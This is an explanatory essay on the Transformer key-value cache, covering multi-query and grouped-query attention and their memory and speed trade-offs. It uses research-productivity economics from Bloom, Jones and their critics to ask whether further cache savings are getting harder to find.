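# Are savings in attention memory getting harder to find? The key-value cache from multi-query attention to sparse attention

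## What is the key-value cache, and why does its size matter?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The key-value cache, or KV cache, stores data about those earlier tokens so that the model does not have to process the whole text again at every step. The cache sits in the memory of the chip that runs the model, and it grows with every token the model reads or writes.

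In short exchanges, the cache takes up little memory. With a long document, a large body of code or a long chain of reasoning, it can take up more memory than the model itself, and the time the chip spends fetching it can determine how fast the model generates text. Since 2019, researchers have several times redesigned attention, the part of the model that fills and reads the cache, to reduce this memory and time. Whether such savings are getting harder to find depends on how much each redesign saved, how much quality it lost and how much research it took.

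### Attention, and what the model stores

Most language models today are Transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A Transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and passes it through a stack of layers, commonly 30 to 130. Each layer consists mainly of a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector on its own, and an attention step, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

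For every token, the attention step multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token t, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including t (it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results). It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

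output for token t = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, where the weights wᵢ are the softmax of qₜ·kᵢ / √d

In the sentence "Anna left the letter on the desk and came back for it", the query for "it" might score highly against the key for "letter". The output for "it" would then consist mostly of the value for "letter".

One set of weights can express only one such pattern of relations, so each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called attention heads. In the original design, multi-head attention (MHA), every head has its own three matrices and therefore its own queries, keys and values.

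In a model that writes text, each token attends only to itself and to the tokens before it. Later tokens can't change its key or value in any layer, so the model can compute both once and store them. It doesn't store the token's query, which it needs only in the step that processes that token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to model architectures, describes the cache as a trade-off that uses more memory to save computation, and the saving is large for long texts. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, a model with a cache processes about 101,000 tokens. Without one, it would have to run the entire text through every layer again for each new token, processing some 100 million tokens in all.

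### Prefill and decode

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) divides a model's handling of a request into two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads the prompt, whose tokens are all available from the start, so the chip processes them in parallel and fills the cache in one pass. In decode, the model has to write the answer one token at a time, because each token is part of the input for the next.

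Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, timed a small translation model with ordinary multi-head attention on sequences of 128 tokens. The half of the model that writes the translation took 46 microseconds per token, compared with 1.7 for the half that reads the source sentence in parallel.

An accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), stores both the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the cache in its memory, and must move them to its computing cores before using them. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 19.2 terabytes of memory traffic per second, or about 208 operations per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes the roofline model, in which a computation that does fewer operations than this per byte fetched is limited by the speed of the memory, leaving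 the arithmetic units idle part of the time.

During decode, attention does far less arithmetic per byte fetched than the chip can. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, counts the work for one head that compares one query with s cached tokens, where each key and value has d numbers. The dot products take about 2sd operations and the weighted average another 2sd, so 4sd in total. The chip fetches s keys and s values, which at two bytes per number is also 4sd bytes. That is about one operation per byte, where the chip could do 208, so faster arithmetic would not speed up this step. Prefill avoids the problem because the chip fetches a weight or a key once and then uses it for thousands of tokens.

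Batching, which means running one decode step for many users together, is a partial remedy. All users share the same weights, so a single fetch serves the whole batch. But each conversation has its own cache, so a batch of 32 users requires fetching 32 caches. Pope and colleagues give the example of a model with more than 500 billion parameters and multi-head attention. With 512 users and only 2,048 tokens each, its caches would total 3 terabytes, three times the size of the model.

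So batching reduces the weight traffic per user and leaves cache traffic as the main load. Singh calculates the context length at which cache traffic overtakes weight traffic for Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. It is 427,000 tokens with one user, 13,400 per user with 32 users, and 1,700 per user with 256. These figures come from specifications, not measurements. If anything, they understate the problem, because Llama-3-70B's cache is already one eighth the size it would be with multi-head attention.

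Prefill also takes time, and a smaller cache does not automatically reduce it. *Challenges in Deploying Long-Context Transformers* (Fu, 2024) analyzes a 34-billion-parameter model on an older NVIDIA chip, the A100. Reading a 50,000-token prompt takes at least 14 seconds, and writing a 250-token answer takes about 10. The cache accounts for little more than one of those 10 seconds, because with a single user the chip spends most of its time fetching weights. The bigger problem in this example is that a cache of that length fills the remaining memory, so the chip can serve only one user at a time.

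### How large the cache gets

The size follows directly from the design. For each token, every layer stores one key and one value per key-value head:

stored bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length d of each vector. In multi-head attention, the number of key-value heads equals the number of query heads. Designs that share keys and values between query heads, such as multi-query and grouped-query attention, have fewer key-value heads.

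One worked example makes it possible to compare designs on equal terms. Let the reference model have 95 layers, 64 query heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. With multi-head attention it stores

2 × 95 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 3,112,960 bytes per token,

or about 3.1 megabytes for a single word or piece of a word. At 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the cache reaches 311 gigabytes. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. One reader's novel would overflow one of the largest accelerators on the market before the operator had loaded any of the model's weights.

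The shape of the reference model is not unusual. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) applies the same formula to a model with 80 layers and 64 heads and gets 336 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. Small models can also need large caches. In Patel and Singh's table, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which uses multi-head attention, has 13.4 gigabytes of weights. Its cache takes 2.1 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens and would take 68.7 gigabytes at 128,000, a length well beyond what that model can handle. The memory use of multi-head attention was therefore manageable at the context lengths common in 2019 or 2020, but became a problem as contexts grew longer.

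### Three costs that can move separately

"The cost of the cache" can mean three different things, and a design may cut one of them while leaving the others alone.

| Cost | What it counts | Formula under MHA | Reference model, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bytes per token | Memory the cache occupies for each token of context, over all layers | 2 × layers × heads × d × bytes per number | 3.1 MB (311 GB in total) |
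| Read traffic | Bytes of cache the chip fetches to produce one new token | stored bytes per token × context length | 311 GB |
| Attention compute | Arithmetic operations spent on attention for one new token | 4 × layers × heads × d × context length | 311 billion operations |

The last row uses Singh's count, which leaves out the softmax and other small terms. At the listed speeds of one Rubin GPU, fetching 311 gigabytes would take about 16 milliseconds, while doing the 311 billion operations would take less than 0.1 milliseconds.

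Storage determines how many conversations fit on a chip, and read traffic determines how long each step takes. NVIDIA's engineers make the same distinction between the capacity and the bandwidth of the Rubin GPU's memory. Under multi-head attention, storage, read traffic and arithmetic rise and fall together, but later designs can reduce one without reducing the others. If several query heads share one set of keys, storage and traffic drop while the arithmetic stays the same, since every query still has to be compared with every key. If the model keeps the whole cache but fetches only selected parts of it, traffic drops but storage stays the same.

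### From a smaller cache to cheaper tokens

Fu calculates how many users a chip can serve at once by subtracting the size of the weights from the chip's memory and dividing the remainder by the size of one user's cache. If the weights take up 140 of a Rubin GPU's 288 gigabytes and each user's cache takes up 37, the remaining 148 gigabytes hold four caches. In every decode step, the chip reads all 288 gigabytes, which takes 15 milliseconds, and produces four tokens, one per user.

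A smaller cache saves money mostly by allowing a larger batch. If a new design shrinks each cache to a quarter of its size, the chip can serve sixteen users instead of four. It still reads 288 gigabytes in 15 milliseconds, but it produces sixteen tokens instead of four, so each token costs a quarter as much. If the operator stays with four users, the chip reads 177 gigabytes per step and finishes in about 9 milliseconds. Each user then gets text 1.6 times as fast, but the cost per token falls only by the same factor of 1.6.

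*ReasonAlloc* (2026) measures this effect for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on a consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. With the full cache and answers of 16,000 tokens, the GPU could handle two sequences at once and produced 40 tokens per second. With a fixed cap on the cache size, it handled eight and produced 219. Output grew more than the batch did because each step also had less data to fetch. The cap discards cache entries, which risks reducing accuracy. A change of architecture may avoid that risk, but a smaller cache leaves room for a larger batch either way.

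### Four ways to shrink it

The total size of a cache is the stored bytes per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and each factor in that product is a place to save. Raschka sorts the known methods in much this way:

1. Smaller entries. The layer stores fewer numbers per token, either because heads share keys and values or because it keeps a compressed vector in their place.
2. Fewer entries along the sequence. The model drops old tokens, or merges several into one.
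3. Fewer layers with their own cache. Some layers reuse the keys and values of another layer.
4. Fewer bits per number. The cache holds each number in 8 or 4 bits where it used to take 16.

These factors can probably be reduced a good deal. Fu points out that a million tokens of plain text take up 3 to 10 megabytes on disk. The reference model's cache for the same text is at least 300,000 times as large, so the amount of information in the text is far from limiting how small the cache could be. Shrinking the cache to the size of the text is not a realistic target, though, because the cache holds the results of computation on the text in a form the model can use immediately, and the hard part is to compress it without losing that.

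Savings from different factors multiply in bytes, so a design that halved all four would leave one sixteenth of the cache. Gains in speed do not multiply, because the chip still has to fetch the weights. For Llama-3-70B with one user and 512,000 tokens of context, Singh calculates that decode is 1.91 times as fast with a cache one eighth the size, and 1.37 times as fast with a cache half the size. The two cuts together make it 2.05 times as fast, not the 2.6 times that multiplication would suggest. On the same model and chip, halving the cache adds less speed the smaller the cache already is, so the same series of designs can look different when measured by bytes saved than by speed gained.

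## What would show that savings are getting harder to find?

Economists have asked the same question about computer chips, crops, medicines and whole economies, and their methods also work for the cache. "Harder to find" has several meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Fishing out and standing on shoulders

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Charles Jones argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the history of industrialized countries contradicts this prediction, and he proposed a modified model that fits the evidence.

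*Growth and Ideas*, a later survey by Jones, describes two ways in which past discoveries affect present research. They can make researchers more productive, an effect known as standing on shoulders. They can also use up the easiest finds, which is known as fishing out. In a pond stocked with only 100 fish, each new fish may be harder to catch than the last. Both effects plausibly apply to the cache. Someone who redesigns attention in 2026 can build on seven years of earlier designs, but others have already found the simplest savings. Data on progress usually measure only the net effect.

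### Research productivity and Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured that balance in many fields. They define research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of output, such as crop yield, divided by the research effort behind it. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep output growing by the same percentage every year. To measure effort, they divide spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which differs from a headcount because part of the money buys equipment.

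Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. That rate stayed roughly the same between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start, and research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year.

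The size of the fall depends heavily on whose research one counts. Bloom and colleagues find a factor of 8 when they weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and a factor of 347 when they count Intel alone. The Intel figure mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Every version shows a large decline, but the range suggests that any count of the research behind a handful of attention designs could also depend heavily on whose work is included.

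### The growth equation

A standard equation separates the influences on progress:

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is efficiency, for example the number of tokens whose cache fits in a gigabyte at a given quality, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- E is research effort per year.
- c is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Below 1 they make less than that, for instance because they duplicate each other's work.
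- β (beta) describes how much harder proportional gains become as efficiency rises.

Research productivity is constant when β = 0. When β is between 0 and 1, a researcher adds more to A in absolute terms than earlier researchers did, but a smaller percentage. When β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too, and only then does "fishing out" outweigh "standing on shoulders" in Jones's sense. Bloom and colleagues, however, count ideas as getting harder to find whenever β is above 0.

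Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = c · E^λ / A^β

Suppose that A grows at a steady rate. Then the right-hand side has to stay constant, so E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. That requires λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of A), or

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If yearly effort grows at a steady percentage, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same percentage, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. When λ = 1, steady growth isn't necessary, because integrating the equation shows that A^β rises linearly with cumulative effort, however unevenly the work is spread over the years.

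Research productivity can fall at similar rates even when r differs widely. From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while yearly research effort doubled about four times, so r is roughly 5. For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4, which makes r about 0.3 if λ is 1. Yet research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for chips and 5.3% for the economy. The fall was fast for chips because research effort grew so quickly, even though each doubling of effort brought far more improvement than in the wider economy.

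When r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency. This threshold matters most if AI systems do the research themselves, because each gain in efficiency then adds to research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that, in that case, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Its estimate of r for a chess engine is about 0.83.

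### A worked example

The reference model with multi-head attention stores 3,113 kilobytes per token, so a gigabyte holds the cache for 321 tokens. Suppose attention research up to that point took 100 researcher-years, and λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so r = 2. Each doubling of cumulative effort then doubles efficiency twice, a fourfold gain. The effort figures are invented, and the others are rounded.

| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Effort in this step | Kilobytes per token | Kilobytes saved | Tokens per gigabyte | Tokens gained | Ratio |
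|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | | 3,113 | | 321 | | |
| 200 | 100 | 778 | 2,335 | 1,285 | 964 | 4 |
| 400 | 200 | 195 | 584 | 5,140 | 3,855 | 4 |
| 800 | 400 | 49 | 146 | 20,559 | 15,419 | 4 |

Each step is a fourfold gain and takes twice the work of the one before. Research productivity therefore falls from two doublings per 100 researcher-years to one, and then to a half, while r stays at 2. With λ = 1, research productivity equals c/A^β, so it falls as A rises for any β above 0. A higher r makes the fall slower for a given gain in efficiency, but only an infinite r would prevent it.

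### Bytes, tokens or ratios

The same table can support three different conclusions about research, depending on how the return is measured. In kilobytes saved per researcher-year, the return drops from 23 to 2.9 to 0.4, which looks like a collapse. In tokens gained per gigabyte, it rises from 10 to 19 to 39, so research seems to get more rewarding. In ratios, it halves with each step.

Much of the difference is arithmetic. After the last step only 49 kilobytes per token remain, so no later design can save more than that, even by eliminating the cache. The bytes saved would therefore shrink in any successful series of designs. Measuring tokens per gigabyte has the opposite bias, making later savings look larger. Trimming the final cache by 5% would make room for another 1,080 tokens per gigabyte, more than the initial fourfold cut added.

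Ratios have neither bias, because a later ratio can be larger or smaller than an earlier one. They are also the same in both units, since a quarter of the bytes per token means four times the tokens per gigabyte. And they match the increase in batch size an operator gets, whether the cache started large or small. Bloom and colleagues likewise treat an idea as a proportional improvement. They admit that this definition is convenient and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

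A new design's saving should be measured against what earlier designs had already achieved. A design that stores one sixteenth as much as multi-head attention has added only a factor of 4 if an earlier design had already reached one quarter. The two designs must also deliver about the same quality, and the comparison must use the same measure for both, whether stored bytes, read traffic or attention compute. Steps of different sizes are easier to compare as doublings, with an eightfold saving counting as three and a twofold saving as one.

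### Three claims and how to test them

Someone who says that cache savings are getting harder to find could mean any of three things.

| Claim | Pattern that would support it | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is smaller | Ratios over the best earlier design decline, for example 8, then 4, then 2 | Ratios hold steady or grow |
| Each step costs more effort | Each doubling of efficiency takes more researcher-years than the last | Researcher-years per doubling hold steady or fall |
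| r is declining | Each doubling of cumulative effort brings fewer doublings of efficiency | Doublings per doubling of effort hold steady or rise |

The easiest pattern to check is whether each new saving is smaller than the last, because this requires no data on research effort. But shrinking savings are weak evidence that savings are getting harder to find. If three twofold savings took less work in total than an earlier eightfold saving did, savings became easier to find, even though each one was smaller.

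Bloom and colleagues found that effort per step rose for Moore's law. A similar rise for the cache would show that proportional gains now require more effort, and in that sense it would show fishing out. But the equation predicts this rise for any constant r, even a very favorable one, so it would not show that the supply of savings is running low.

A declining r would be more serious, because progress would keep slowing even if research effort kept growing at the same percentage rate. Suppose the last fourfold gain in the worked example had taken 1,200 researcher-years instead of 400. Cumulative effort would have doubled twice, from 400 to 1,600, while efficiency also doubled twice, so r would have dropped from 2 to 1.

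This claim is also the hardest to test, because the result depends on when the count of past research begins. Suppose that another 100 researcher-years of earlier work had contributed to the designs in the table. Cumulative effort would then be 200, 300, 500 and 900, and the same three gains would give an r of 3.4, then 2.7, then 2.4. The steady r would become a declining one, even though the designs and the work done on them had not changed. A decline in r is convincing only if it holds under different assumptions about when the count begins.

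A short record may also cover only one phase of a longer history. Bloom and colleagues found that productivity in some cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Jones (2023), in *How I Work and Other Random Points*, sketches several futures compatible with the same past: increasing returns, waves of progress driven by new general-purpose technologies, or an end to new ideas. The cache record covers about seven years and a handful of major designs, so a fall in r could be the start of exhaustion or a lull between two waves.

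### The dispute over Bloom and colleagues

Critics mostly accept that research effort has grown much faster than output, but they dispute the cause. The essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, in the magazine Asterisk, argues that output depends on more than ideas. If plant breeders develop better seeds and farmers don't buy them, crop yields stagnate even though the research succeeded.

The essay relies on a study of patents, a more direct measure of invention. The current version, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years. The average number of patents per unit of research input has risen, but firms' growth has declined after accounting for growth in their patents. According to Asterisk, an earlier version estimated that patents per research dollar had risen 50% since 1977, although the data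 vary too much to be sure of a rise. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, tripled. The essay attributes slower growth to markets in which productive firms no longer gain ground on less productive ones.

This is a strong objection to using sales or economic growth as a measure of ideas. It is weaker for Moore's law, which Asterisk itself considers perhaps the most compelling evidence in the paper, since transistors per chip is an engineering measure. Stored bytes per token is also an engineering measure, because it depends on a model's design and not on whether anyone adopts the model. The two definitions of an idea also differ. A patent counts as one idea whether it improves a product by 50% or by 1%, whereas Bloom and colleagues count the percentage. Patents per dollar could rise while each patent contributed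 less. Counting papers on attention would have the same problem.

Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested fishing out on US firms and found that the production of new knowledge increases with the existing stock. They conclude that fishing out does not appear to explain the decline in research productivity. Part of their disagreement with Bloom and colleagues may come from the two thresholds for β. When β is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps researchers produce more new knowledge, as Klüppel and Knott found, but proportional gains still get harder, as Bloom and colleagues found. Klüppel and Knott also report that productivity keeps declining after they account for knowledge and research labor, which suggests a cause beyond the mechanism in the equation. Bloom and colleagues mention that companies may do more research just to defend their market position,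 and that a decline in basic research may have made other research less productive.

A blog post, *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, criticizes Bloom and colleagues for attributing the whole decline to β. The returns to adding researchers or to putting ideas to use could also be responsible, and endless combinations of the three would fit the same data. The post compares this to a car that burns more fuel for the same acceleration, which could be because the engine is worn or because the car is going uphill.

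Bloom and colleagues tested one alternative, λ = 3/4, and the yearly decline for chips shrank from 6.8% to 5.1%. But r barely changes. A 5.1% decline with 35% growth gives β of about 0.15, and 0.75 divided by 0.15 is again about 5. When growth is steady, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β much more reliably than either number alone, so r can be informative for the cache even if nobody can say how much researchers working on attention duplicate each other's work.

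Dividing a year's growth by the same year's number of researchers also ignores the delay between research and its results, as Alston and Pardey (2022) point out in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and may lose value over time. Using cumulative effort partly solves this problem by crediting a new design to all earlier work, but it still treats old and recent work as equally useful.

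### When a new method replaces an exhausted one

Bloom and colleagues consider the objection that each line of products may have limited room for improvement, and that progress continues because people invent new lines, such as steam power, then electricity, then the semiconductor. They respond with figures for the whole US economy, where gains from new lines would have to appear. Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. They concede that the search for new lines could be as productive as ever if all the additional research went into improving existing products. They think this unlikely, since they see no reason why a growing economy would hold the number of people searching for new lines constant.

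Figures for a whole economy can also mislead in the other direction. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many products, research on each product may be as productive as before. Jones says the paper was a response to this argument, which is why it examines individual products, such as chips, as well as the whole economy.

A method of saving cache memory, such as sharing keys and values between heads or storing a compressed vector, is the equivalent of a product line. A method can reach a hard limit, since heads cannot share fewer than one set of keys and values per layer. Reaching that limit exhausts the method but doesn't show whether the next one will take more research to shrink the cache by the same ratio. Answering that requires counting the research effort across all methods, including designs that failed, because the search for a new method is part of the effort of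 developing it.

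## How much did sharing keys and values between heads save?

In 2019 Shazeer proposed multi-query attention (MQA), in which each head in a layer has its own queries but all the heads share one set of keys and values. With 64 heads, this shrinks the cache to one sixty-fourth of its original size. MQA was the first design to share keys and values between heads, and it already saved as much as sharing within a layer can, because each layer needs at least one set. Most models since then have used a milder form, grouped-query attention (GQA), which needs a larger cache than MQA but loses less quality.

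### One set of keys and values for all heads

In Shazeer's test models, which have eight heads per layer, multi-query attention works like this:

1. The layer multiplies the token's vector by eight query matrices, one per head, as in multi-head attention.
2. It multiplies the same vector by one key matrix and one value matrix, and adds the resulting key and value to the cache.
3. Each head compares its own query with the shared keys, which gives it its own set of weights.
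4. Each head averages the shared values under its own weights and passes the result through its own output matrix.

Different heads can therefore still attend to different tokens. In the sentence about Anna's letter, one head could put most of its weight on "letter" and another on "desk". But the layer now stores a single description of "letter" that all eight heads have to use, instead of one for each head.

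To see what this does for speed, Shazeer divides the amount of data the chip fetches by the amount of arithmetic it does. Let n be the number of tokens, d the length of a token's vector, h the number of heads and b the number of sequences in the batch. Leaving out constant factors, and assuming that n is no larger than d, writing n tokens for every sequence takes about bnd² operations in either design. With multi-head attention, the chip fetches about bn²d numbers from the cache and nd² from the weights. With multi-query attention, each key has only d/h numbers, so the cache traffic drops to bn²d/h. Dividing by bnd² gives

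multi-head attention: n/d + 1/b

multi-query attention: n/(dh) + 1/d + 1/b

The 1/d term covers the new token's own vectors and is small. A larger batch shrinks 1/b but not n/d. Sharing keys and values between heads divides n/d by h.

Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025) invert the ratio in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, counting operations per byte fetched. With long contexts, multi-query attention raises this from about 1 to about h, because all h heads use each key the chip fetches. For the reference model h is 64, but a Rubin GPU can do 208 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so fetching the cache would still take longer than the arithmetic.

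### Sharing heads compared with shrinking them

There are simpler ways to get a cache one eighth the size, such as using fewer heads or shorter keys and values. Shazeer tested these too, on an English-to-German translation model with 211 million parameters and a language model with 192 million. He widened the feed-forward layers to make up for the smaller attention layers, so every version of a model had the same total number of parameters. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one by a human, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and lower is better.

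| Design | Query heads | Length of each key | Numbers cached per token and layer | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 8 | 128 | 2,048 | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Multi-query | 8 | 128 | 256 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| Multi-head, shrunk | 1 | 128 | 256 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| Multi-head, shrunk | 2 | 64 | 256 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| Multi-head, shrunk | 4 | 32 | 256 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
| Multi-head, shrunk | 8 | 16 | 256 | 25.8 | 30.9 |

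The last five rows have the same cache size. At that size, sharing raised perplexity by 1%, while shrinking the heads raised it by 3 to 4%. So most of the benefit of many heads seems to come from their separate queries, and the model can do without most of the separate keys and values.

Multi-query attention barely reduced translation quality. On a second set of sentences, it scored 27.5 against 27.7 when the model picked the most likely word at each step, and 28.5 against 28.4 when the model searched over four candidate translations. But the models were small and the texts were short, so it remained unclear whether the loss would stay small at the scale of later language models.

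### Twelve times faster with an eighth of the cache

The translation model's decoder, the half that writes the output, became 12 times faster, with its time per token falling from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while its cache shrank eightfold. An eightfold cut in the time spent on the cache could not by itself have made the decoder more than 8 times faster.

Shazeer does not explain the difference, but another test in the paper offers a clue. The decoder ordinarily attends to all 128 tokens of its own output, but in "local" versions of both models it attends to only the latest 32. This saved 23 microseconds per token in the multi-head model and 0.5 in the multi-query model. The multi-query model had an eighth as much cache to skip, so it should have saved about 3 microseconds if time depended only on bytes. Allowing for rounding, each byte of this cache added about five to seven times as much time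 in the multi-head model as in the multi-query model.

A likely reason is that Google's TPU chips, on which Shazeer ran the tests, multiply two matrices much more efficiently than they multiply a matrix by a single vector. In multi-head attention, each head multiplies its own matrix of keys by a single query, whereas multi-query attention can multiply one shared matrix by eight queries at once.

The test also made the cache matter more than it would in many real systems. Shazeer's program padded the cache of the decoder's own output to 128 positions from the first step, so it handled about twice as much data as a program that let the cache grow with the text. Padding can bring the speed-up closer to 8 but not past it, because it affects both designs equally.

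With the search over four candidates, time per token fell from 203 microseconds to 32, a factor of only 6.3. Training, which processes tokens in parallel, hardly got faster. The eightfold cut in bytes follows from the design and holds on any chip, but the speed-up depends on the chip, the program and the decoding method.

### Adoption by AlphaCode and PaLM

Multi-query attention was especially attractive for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming, which writes up to a million programs per problem and submits at most ten. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) compares multi-query and multi-head attention in two models with about 1.2 billion parameters each. The multi-query model produced 4.74 programs per second on each TPU and solved 17.3% of problems, while the multi-head model produced 0.37 and solved 17.0%. Again the speed-up (13-fold) was larger than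 the cut in the cache (11-fold). In this case the smaller cache also allowed larger batches.

Google used multi-query attention in PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. A model that large has to run on many chips, which creates a difficulty that small models don't have. Engineers usually split attention by giving each chip some of the heads, along with their keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, so every chip needs a copy of it.

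Pope and colleagues measured how much this matters on 64 TPUs, with 128 sequences at a time. The memory they set aside for the cache had room for 1,320 tokens per sequence with multi-head attention, but only 660 with multi-query attention split by heads. Each chip held one of the 64 heads under multi-head attention, but a full copy of the shared head under multi-query attention. The shared head was twice as long (256 numbers, to keep the parameter count equal), so each token took up twice as much memory on each chip.

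They solved this by splitting the cache by conversation, so each chip stores the complete cache for a few conversations. The chips then have to exchange the new token's queries, keys and values at every step, but these are tiny compared with the cache. The limit rose to 43,000 tokens, about 32 times what multi-head attention allowed. At short contexts the speed gain was small, because the feed-forward layers took up nearly all the time.

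### Lower quality and unstable training

Later tests on larger models were less favorable to multi-query attention than Shazeer's tests. In *Bifurcated Attention*, Athiwaratkun, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters with multi-head attention, multi-query attention and designs in between. At every size, the multi-head models predicted text best and the multi-query models worst. The gap stayed steady as the models grew, and a multi-query model needed about 10% more parameters to match a multi-head one.

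Training could also fail. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several multi-query versions of T5-Large, a Google model that takes one text as input and generates another. The error jumped repeatedly during training, and all the finished models broke down as soon as further training began on tasks with long inputs. PaLM and AlphaCode used multi-query attention successfully, so the instability probably depends on the model and the training recipe.

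Google was similarly cautious with its open Gemma models. According to *Gemma* (2024), the 2-billion-parameter version uses multi-query attention because tests showed it works well at small scales, while the 7-billion-parameter version keeps multi-head attention.

### Grouped-query attention

Ainslie and colleagues proposed grouped-query attention as a compromise. It divides the query heads into groups and stores one set of keys and values for each group. In the version called GQA-8, the reference model's 64 heads form eight groups, so heads 1 to 8 share the first set, heads 9 to 16 share the second, and so on. With one group, the design is MQA, and with 64 groups it is multi-head attention.

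They also showed how to convert a finished multi-head model instead of training a new one. Within each group, they average the heads' key matrices into one and do the same with the value matrices, so each new key is the average of the old ones. This worked better than keeping one head's matrices or starting from random numbers. The model then trains for another 5% of its original training steps to adapt. GQA-8 worked reasonably well before this extra training but MQA did not, which fits the idea that averaging all the heads into one destroys more of what the model has learned. Doubling the extra training to 10% added little.

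The main test used T5-XXL, a much larger model in the same family as T5-Large. The score is an average over five summarization datasets, one translation dataset and one question-answering dataset.

| Model | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, multi-head | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| T5-XXL, multi-head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5-XXL, MQA | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5-XXL, GQA-8 | 0.28 | 47.1 |

MQA made the large model 6.3 times as fast and lowered its score by 0.6 points, while GQA-8 made it 5.4 times as fast and lowered its score by 0.1. Even the MQA version was faster and scored higher than the smaller multi-head model, so converting a large model was a better way to get speed than using a small one. The converted GQA models also trained stably.

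Ainslie and colleagues call their measure of summary quality flawed, and they did not compare the converted model with one that used GQA from the start. The converted models also had slightly more training in total than the multi-head original, which may have raised their scores a little. Still, later tests on other kinds of models mostly support their findings. *Llama 2* (2023) compares the three designs in Meta's 30-billion-parameter models, all trained from scratch on 150 billion tokens. GQA-8 did about as well as multi-head attention on most tasks and better than MQA on average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, multi-head attention scored 28.0, GQA 26.9 and MQA 26.5, but random guessing scores 25, so these models were too weak for the differences to mean much. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports averages of 50.8 for GQA and 50.3 for multi-head attention in a 9-billion-parameter model, but its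 GQA version had two query heads per group, which only halves the cache.

Several teams developed grouping separately. AlphaCode's two largest models had 4 and 16 sets of keys and values per layer in 2022, a year before the GQA paper. Ainslie and colleagues credit Markus Rabe with developing the same design independently, and *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes it as a concurrent development of the Falcon project. Some of the research effort behind GQA was therefore duplicated, which a λ below 1 represents in the growth equation.

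### Eight sets for eight chips

Grouping also fits the way companies run large models. Meta planned to run its largest Llama 2 models on eight GPUs, splitting attention by heads. Each GPU would then store one set of keys and values under either method, because GQA-8's eight sets are divided among the GPUs and MQA's only set is copied to each one. In the reference model, that is 48,640 bytes per token on each GPU. MQA would therefore have saved no memory over GQA-8, and Meta chose GQA for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models.

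Splitting by conversation, as Pope and colleagues did, would have avoided the copies. Meta's engineers decided against it because it works only when there are more conversations than chips, and because the extra communication is not always worthwhile.

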